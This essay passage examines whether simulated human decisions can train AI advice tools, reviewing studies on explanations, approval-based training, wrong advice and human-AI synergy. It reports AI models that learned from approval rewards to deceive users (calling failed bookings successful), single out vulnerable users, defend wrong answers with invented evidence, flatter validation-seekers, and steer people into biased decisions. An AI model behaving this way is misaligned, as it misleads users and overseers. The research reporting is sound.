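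In the helpful condition, the chosen decision was a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and what people would probably have decided alone. In the harmful condition, the decision depended on group membership. For example, the explanations pushed people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. About 1,200 new participants saw either these explanations or ones from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME.

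| Task | People whose decisions trained the simulator | Accuracy in the helpful condition | Unfairness between groups in the harmful condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | Significantly higher | Significantly higher (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 80 | Significantly higher | Significantly higher (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 72 | Significantly higher | Significantly higher (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 42 | No clear difference | Marginally higher (p < 0.1) |

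Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positives or false negatives. Each entry in the last column reflects only one of these two measures, and the p-values don't show how large the effects were. In the toxicity task, people given standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

People seldom noticed anything odd. In both conditions, they rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. The clearest exception was in judging toxic texts, where people trusted the AI less with the harmful explanations than with LIME's.

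The helpful condition is the bigger problem for the fifth premise. People made better decisions after reading explanations that contained no information about the AI, and a reward for correct decisions would count this as a success. Shu and colleagues criticise this approach for steering people to a chosen response without improving their understanding of the task. But their own reward doesn't prevent steering either, since the wording of a hint can reveal a verdict.

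In the formula for the value of advice, the helpful and harmful conditions share the same response model, P, and differ only in which actions U rewards, so a more accurate simulator would better serve both helpful and harmful aims. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds courtroom games from historical London trials. The simulated court does best by reaching the right verdict, but the prosecutor does best when the court convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Training small models against courts with varied human biases, instead of perfectly rational ones, made them 2.5% to 12% better at changing beliefs. The models persuaded other models, so the result may not carry over to people.

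### Training for approval

Approval is the easiest target to collect, but training on it can teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage harmful plans when users wanted encouragement, and to say that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often showed no deterioration. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it.

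*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval, and then tested them on real people. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after training, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the question-answering task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, so more careful checking might have reduced the effect.

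The programming reward was a simple user simulator. Reviewers in a pilot study had checked each program with about two easy tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between reviewers, so it predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as a second reviewer would have. Training still made wrong programs more convincing, because the reward targeted approval rather than correctness.

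The models in both experiments are much weaker than current ones. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how a minority of simulated users can change how a model treats everyone else. It used RLVER, a training method that rewards a model for the emotional reactions of simulated users. In RLVER's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

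Zhang and colleagues varied the share of validation-seeking users in training from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. The community had judged half of them to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of those judged at fault that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points.

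Asking for honesty made almost no difference. Among people at fault, the endorsement rate rose 11 points for those who asked the model to say if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't. The model had become more willing to endorse everyone, including people the community had cleared, so it was no worse at telling who was at fault.

Williams and colleagues' model had learned to single out particular users instead. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they told the model during training what each user wanted: it endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others. So the mix of simulated users, and what the model is told about them, can matter as much as how the developer defines the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained mainly one small model, but five of the six usable models released by other developers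 also endorsed more of the at-fault people who asked for honesty than their base models did.

A simulated user's agreement may also be a poor measure of whether advice would convince a real person. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. The simulated users became highly agreeable as soon as they had a reply to react to. If a simulated patient accepts nearly everything, a reward for agreement will score weak advice about as highly as persuasive advice, and even the persuasive advice may be wrong.

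Developers can make approval a better training target by showing raters the outcome before they rate, as Liang and colleagues did with simulated shoppers. Approval then matches correct decisions more closely, but it still doesn't show whether the shopper would have caught a mistake.

### Giving people wrong advice

A developer can test for obedience by giving people some wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that included such advice. People chose exercises for fictional characters with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on six of 21 questions. On each question, a policy decided whether to offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help.

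The researchers trained one policy to maximise accuracy, using the recorded decisions of 142 people. The policy tended to show the AI's recommendation when it was right and nothing when it was wrong. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, accuracy was 75% with this policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. Decisions improved, but partly because the policy hid bad advice, so people didn't have to learn to spot it.

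Putting wrong advice into the training reward is harder than using it in a test. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' LACIE method rewarded a model when listeners rejected its wrong answers. The model learned to hedge, but hedging doesn't help when a tool has no reason to suspect an error. If a developer told the tool to argue for a wrong answer and rewarded it when people disagreed, it could learn to argue badly whenever it got that instruction.

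One solution is to plant the error where the tool can't detect it. The developer could change a kidney test result in the tool's copy of a patient's record and leave the clinician's copy intact. The tool would then give its best advice, but the advice would be wrong. Its reward would depend on whether its explanation let the clinician notice that the two results differed. The patients would have to be invented, since nobody should plant errors in real care.

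The developer must also decide how much these cases count. If accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice count equally, the nudging adviser from the thought experiment scores 50% and the explaining adviser scores 65%. An adviser that everyone ignores scores 60%, assuming that clinicians are equally accurate on both kinds of case. Equal weights therefore rank a useless tool above the nudging adviser, which raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. If the developer instead weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, the score is ordinary aided accuracy, and the nudging and explaining advisers tie again. The weights can't be settled by calculation because they depend on how much the developer values protection against errors.

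A simulator could predict how people respond to wrong advice more easily than the other qualities of sound judgment, because the response is a single decision made straight after reading, like those in Shu and colleagues' data. But it needs enough examples of people seeing bad advice, and a good tool produces few. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a dataset as large as Shu and colleagues', with 21,263 decisions, would contain only about 1,060 responses to wrong advice. A developer would therefore have to plant errors while collecting the data as well. Role-played users can't replace these records because they know too much and agree too readily.

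### Taking the tool away

A person who has learned to judge better should still do so without the tool, but in several experiments people didn't. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real, and discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. The conversations raised accuracy by 21% on average. But when the same people judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

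*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline. It also describes two experiments with better controls. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. In the other, consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources.

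Even brief use of an AI assistant can make people do worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used it did worse and skipped problems more often, which was the study's measure of persistence.

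These results show that aided accuracy can rise while unaided accuracy stalls or falls, but they don't show that this always happens. The hint-giving chatbot suggests that the tool's design matters. Buçinca and colleagues tried to find a design that helps people learn by training a second policy to maximise people's scores on six final questions answered without help. In the first experiment, only people who don't enjoy demanding thinking learned more from this policy than from the accuracy policy. In the second, larger experiment, it had no clear advantage for anyone.

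The researchers partly blame a weak signal about learning. Their 142 participants made nearly 3,000 decisions with help, and each decision showed whether that kind of help had worked. But learning was measured by one final score per person, which was based on six answers and reflected everything the person had seen. The researchers also suspect that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much.

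A simulator that predicted unaided accuracy would face the same shortage of data. It would need records of each person receiving many pieces of advice and then making decisions alone, preferably on new topics and after a delay. *Verification Learning Theory* suggests a delay of months, and by then the tool in training would have changed many times. Learning is also hard to predict, as Soós and colleagues found with their simulated reader.

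A badly designed withdrawal test can also make a habit look like a skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 289 medical students diagnosed cases alone after training with different kinds of AI support. In all 30 cases that tested whether they had learned a hidden sign of disease, the right answer was "positive". A student could score higher just by saying "positive" more often. Including healthy patients who look similar would help show whether students had learned the sign or were just saying "positive" more often.

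Testing people with wrong advice and testing them after the help is withdrawn can give conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues found that people were more likely to go along with a wrong AI when it gave only an explanation than when it gave other kinds of help. Yet explanations alone were the most common kind of help in the policy that taught people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. A developer who used only one of the tests might reject a tool that does well on the other.

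### Asking people for their reasons

A developer could also ask people why they made a decision. Asking whether they understood the advice isn't enough, because Li and Yin's participants rated explanations that explained nothing as highly as standard ones. Even when people give a reason, they may be repeating one that is false or that they don't understand. Wen and colleagues found that their trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, which a reader could easily repeat.

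A more informative test changes the case so that the tool's reason no longer applies. Suppose a tool advises against a drug because the patient's kidneys can't clear it. The developer then shows the clinician a similar patient with healthy kidneys. A clinician who understood the reason will now consider the drug, while one who only learned to avoid it won't.

A fitted simulator could predict this second decision if it had records of people judging such pairs of cases. Predicting what people would write is less promising, because a language model can produce fluent reasons for almost any choice, including ones a real clinician would never have thought of. Training it to give realistic reasons would require written explanations from real people, and experts who agree on whether each reason is sound and fits the case.

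### When steering is acceptable

The right drug helps a patient however the clinician chose it, so it may seem perverse to penalise a tool for getting people to make the right decision. Explanations also take time to read, and people who weigh advice for themselves sometimes reject it when it is right.

The thought experiment shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose clinicians follow the explaining adviser in 90% of the cases where it is right and overrule it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong, regardless of its overall accuracy.

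| Accuracy of the adviser | People's accuracy with nudging | People's accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 87.5% |

Above 80%, obedience produces better decisions than judgment. At 95%, a clinic that insisted on explanations would give 7.5 more wrong treatments per 100 patients. That would be hard to justify to the patients unless the clinicians' growing skill later prevented at least as many errors.

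Steering is therefore a reasonable aim when a tool is much more accurate than its users, will always be available, and makes mistakes that do little harm or are easy to reverse. A driver using a navigation app doesn't need to learn the route, and soon finds out about a wrong turn. A trainee doctor does need to learn, in order to work without the tool and notice its mistakes. Even a very accurate forecaster shouldn't steer a voter's decision about the minimum wage, because that decision also depends on values the voter is entitled to weigh.

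Where steering is acceptable, people should know about it and agree to it. A clinic could tell its staff that red warnings are meant to be followed and publish how often the warnings are right. Li and Yin's participants had no such information, and their ratings suggest that most of them couldn't tell from the explanations alone whether the designer was trying to help or mislead them. Someone other than the user would therefore have to check which decisions the tool was trained to produce and keep measuring its accuracy. If its accuracy fell from 95% to 60% with a new group of patients, clinicians who had learned to follow the tool would be right no more often than clinicians working alone.

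## Whether better simulators would shift the balance away from autonomy

When clinicians do best by following a tool's every recommendation, a clinic has little reason to leave the decision with them. People who want to train tools on simulated decisions hope that fewer decisions will be handed over to AI. For that to happen, tools have to improve more than autonomous agents do, which is the proposal's sixth premise. If better simulators raised tools' accuracy by five points and agents' by ten, people would have more reason to hand over decisions than they have now.

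### Simulated users also train agents

Developers already train agents with simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict what happens after an agent acts, and it groups user simulators with simulated websites and computer terminals.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight practice environments in which an agent serves a user. In one, a simulated user wants to book a trip but hasn't stated every preference. The agent can ask a question, search for flights and hotels, or pick an option. It earns 0.2 points for a question that brings out a preference or for a successful search, 1 point for picking the best option, and 0.8 for picking a suitable but inferior one. Other environments cover customer service, persuasion and guessing games.

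When an agent books travel for a simulated user, the user only reveals preferences and the agent makes the choice. Practice with a more realistic simulated user would help the agent book the right trip more reliably, which would make handing over the booking more attractive.

The researchers also had to decide how to reward a conversation with many turns. Rewarding each turn only for its own result made training collapse, because even useful questions often earned nothing. It worked better to give every turn the same credit and to score the whole conversation by

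score = r₁ + 0.8 × r₂ + 0.8² × r₃ + …

where r₁ is the number of points earned in the first turn, r₂ in the second, and so on. A right answer worth one point then scores 0.64 in the third turn but only 0.13 in the tenth, so the agent learns to take up less of the user's time. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.565 across the environments after training with this score, compared with 0.508 after training with a plain sum.

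After training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.527, up from 0.293 and ahead of GPT-4o's 0.445. Much of the gain came from environments it had practised in, such as booking trips, where its score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. In environments it hadn't practised in, its success at guessing what a user was thinking of rose from 49% to 61%, but its accuracy at answering general questions with a search engine barely changed.

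Five doctoral students in computer science then played the user in two guessing games. In the game where the model had to guess what the user was thinking of, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 78% of the puzzles with the students and 61% with GPT-4o as the user. The students weren't supposed to reveal the answer but sometimes gave hints, whereas GPT-4o usually answered only yes, no or maybe. In customer service, by contrast, most simulated customers made the agent's job easier than real ones did. The students didn't play with an untrained model, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit of training carried over to people.

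The persuasion environment comes closest to advice. Its simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, and the agent gets more reward the further the user moves towards disagreement. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, training rewards the agent for winning the user's agreement rather than for supporting sound judgment.

Today's simulators probably help agents more than tools. Role-played users can state a traveller's preferences well enough, but they are a poor guide to uptake, which a tool's training depends on. Training with simulated users takes a modest amount of computing power. Qian and colleagues estimate that one training run involved about 4 million requests to the simulated user. The run took a day and a half on eight processors.

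A better *decision* simulator would change this, because an agent that decides for itself has no use for a prediction of what a person would have decided. The sixth premise is therefore most plausible for simulators fitted to records of people using advice. Even those could help some agents. For example, if an agent needs a manager's approval to spend money, a developer could use predictions of the manager's decisions to train the agent to get its plans approved.

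### When the AI decides better alone

Even if decision simulators made tools much better, a person might still do worse with the tool than the AI does alone. Shu and colleagues' experiment on spotting AI-written text is an example.

| Who decides | Hints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | From three leading models, before any training on human decisions | 51.3% |
| Qwen, playing a participant | The same kind of untrained hints | 76.4% |
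| People | Trained on recorded human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% |
| Qwen, trained to give its own verdict | Its own | 85.7% |

The upper two rows cover the same texts, but the 63.7% is an adjusted estimate from a later trial with other texts, so comparisons with it are tentative. People who had HD-RL's hints scored 12.4 points higher than people who had the untrained hints, about half of Qwen's 25.1-point lead. The version of Qwen trained to give verdicts scored another nine points higher, so someone who only wants correct labels would do better to let the model decide.

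This is a common result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, in which the two together do better than either alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, so there was no synergy. The AI systems in those experiments are now old. Stronger systems can give better advice, but the combination then has to outperform a stronger AI working alone.

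The size of that hurdle is easy to calculate for a choice between two options. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. People overrule a share *w* of its wrong recommendations, which corrects an error, and a share *r* of its right ones, which creates an error. They beat the AI if they correct more errors than they create:

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *p* × *r*

or, rearranged,

*w* / *r* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

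If the AI is right 80% of the time, people must be more than four times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. This threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. A tool that helps people notice errors raises *w* / *r*, but the threshold also rises as the AI improves, so tools could improve steadily and still become less competitive with agents.

### A shortlist that beat both the player and the AI

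Synergy is possible, though. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. The map has 100 squares, and some are on fire. At each step the player puts out one burning square, and the fire spreads at random from the others. An AI trained on the game scores every burning square, and the system lets the player choose only from those with the best scores.

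A number, ε, controls the length of this shortlist. The system rescales the AI's scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps every square that scores within about ε of the best. At ε = 0, the player almost always has to make the AI's choice, and at ε = 1, the player can choose any burning square. With the best setting, close to 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone, measured by how much forest caught fire and how soon.

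The players saw the same map as the AI, so they had no private information. They must sometimes have spotted a better move among those the AI rated nearly as good as its top choice. But the researchers chose the best setting using the same games they used to measure its small lead over the AI, which may exaggerate that lead. A stronger AI might also have left the players nothing to add.

The players couldn't overrule the shortlist either. This protected them from their worst mistakes, but they also couldn't correct the AI when it left out the best square. The clinical equivalent would be a system that lets a doctor prescribe only the three drugs it rates highest. That gives the person a real choice, but a narrower one than advice does.

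### Learning from people by adjusting a few settings

Straitouri and colleagues also developed a *bandit algorithm* that finds a good ε by learning directly from players, without a simulator. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines has to spend some coins to find out which one pays best. In the wildfire study, each value of ε is a machine, one person's game is a coin, and the result of the game is the payout.

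The researchers proved that similar values of ε lead to similar average results, so the algorithm doesn't need to try every value. It first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and collects four games at the midpoint of each half. It then drops any interval whose average is too far below the best one and splits the rest in half. It repeats this with 16 games at each new midpoint, then 64, then 256, so it collects most of its games near the best value.

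Because every score comes from a real player, training can't exploit a mistaken prediction about people. But each score costs money. The study cost £5,280, or 33 pence a game. The researchers tested the algorithm by replaying recorded games, and one test used a budget of 30,000 games to set one number. Running that test with live players at the same price would cost about £9,900.

More settings would cost much more. In the version they tested, the researchers' guarantee on the gap between the chosen setting and the best one shrinks in proportion to

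*n*^(−1/(*d* + 2))

where *n* is the number of games and *d* is larger when near-best settings are more widely spread. If *d* is 1, halving the guaranteed gap takes 2³ = 8 times as many games. If a similar rule held for a tool with several settings and *d* rose to 5, it would take 2⁷ = 128 times as many.

| | Bandit in the wildfire game | Simulator for hints (HD-RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 16,000 games | 21,263 decisions |
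| What training can change | One number | The wording of every hint |
| Scoring another candidate | Requires more games with people | Takes one run of a model |
| Main source of error | Luck in small samples | Wrong predictions about unfamiliar wording |

A bandit is therefore the better choice when a developer has only a few things to adjust. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of human behaviour to choose two numbers for displaying confidence, but a bandit might have found those numbers without such a model. A simulator makes more sense for writing advice, because no developer could try every wording on people. A clinic could use both, refining the wording of its warnings against a simulator and then using a bandit to choose how serious a problem must be before a warning turns red.

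### Training an assistant to stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the routine parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make, rather than predict what they will decide. The training maximises *empowerment*, which measures how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Typing a predictable line gives a programmer little influence, so the assistant can type it for them.

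The training data consists of programs that people have already written. Suppose a language model gives the next four words of a program probabilities of 95%, 98%, 90% and 97%, but the fifth only 20%. The probability of the first four together is about 81%, and including the fifth reduces it to 16%. If the threshold is 50%, the assistant learns to write the four words and stop. This training requires no ratings, simulated users or outcome checks.

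In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred the assistant to a strong alternative. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small and covered only programming, but it shows that developers can train an assistant to leave choices to people without modelling those choices.

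But predictable choices aren't always good ones. If the clinicians in Nairobi routinely prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic, an assistant trained on their records would learn to fill it in. The method also doesn't help people make the decisions that the assistant leaves to them. It makes agents leave more room for human judgment, but a judgment-support tool would still have to improve that judgment.

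### What would favour tools

People can add the most when they know something the AI doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues give the examples of a doctor's conversations with patients and a scout's impressions of a player. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and two of every five errors occur because a patient told the doctor something that isn't in the record. A doctor who overrules the AI in exactly those cases raises accuracy to 97%. A tool can help by showing which facts its recommendation relied on, so the doctor can see what is missing.

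But an agent could also ask the doctor or the patient, and training like that of Qian and colleagues teaches agents to ask. The advantage lasts only where people find the information hard to put into words, don't realise it matters, or don't want to share it with a machine. As agents get better at asking questions, fewer decisions will meet any of these conditions.

Some decisions, such as choosing political representatives or accepting the risks of an operation, should stay with people even if an AI would make them more accurately. Because letting the AI decide isn't acceptable in these cases, a tool is worth having if it provides augmentation, which is much easier to achieve than synergy. But a person who is given the decision may simply approve whatever an agent has drafted, without exercising any judgment. Judgment-support tools would therefore benefit most from rules that require people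 to actually consider a decision before approving it.

Shared records of how people respond to advice would also help tools more than agents. Programmers can reuse one another's tests, but most developers of judgment-support tools have had to recruit their own participants. Shu and colleagues released their decision data, and Straitouri and colleagues released their game records. Gao and colleagues reused records from Vodrahalli and colleagues, which shows that such data can remain useful years later. A larger collection might let a simulator learn people's habits that recur across tasks, such as ignoring warnings that appear too often. But the collection would have to cover many kinds of advice, and developers could also use it to steer people.

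### How fast agents are improving

Tools have to gain on agents that are improving very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and they took professionals more than 6,000 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

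| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), and the November figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models account for only part of the increase. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that in the July test, a second agent examined each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This second agent was in effect playing a user, so simulated users were already helping agents do paid work.

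These results also weaken the assumption that agents improve quickly only where a program can check the result. Human evaluators judge every project in the index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the center tried using AI graders, the graders overestimated one recent model's success rate almost threefold, according to 新智元. Training on checkable tasks may still have contributed to the gains, but agents have clearly improved at work that is hard to check. Giving judgment-support tools a reward that is easy to compute might therefore not be enough for them to catch up with agents.

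Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs by itself. In each project, someone has already decided what to commission, but a client who is still wondering whether to build a house may need advice more than a finished drawing.

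Shu and colleagues needed four months to record the decisions for one simulator. From July to November 2026, the best score on the index rose from 16.1% to 41.3%. If a team had started collecting decisions in July, its tool would have had to compete with much stronger agents by November. The recorded decisions could still be useful, because a newer model could write the advice, but the team would have to check the simulator's predictions with people again.
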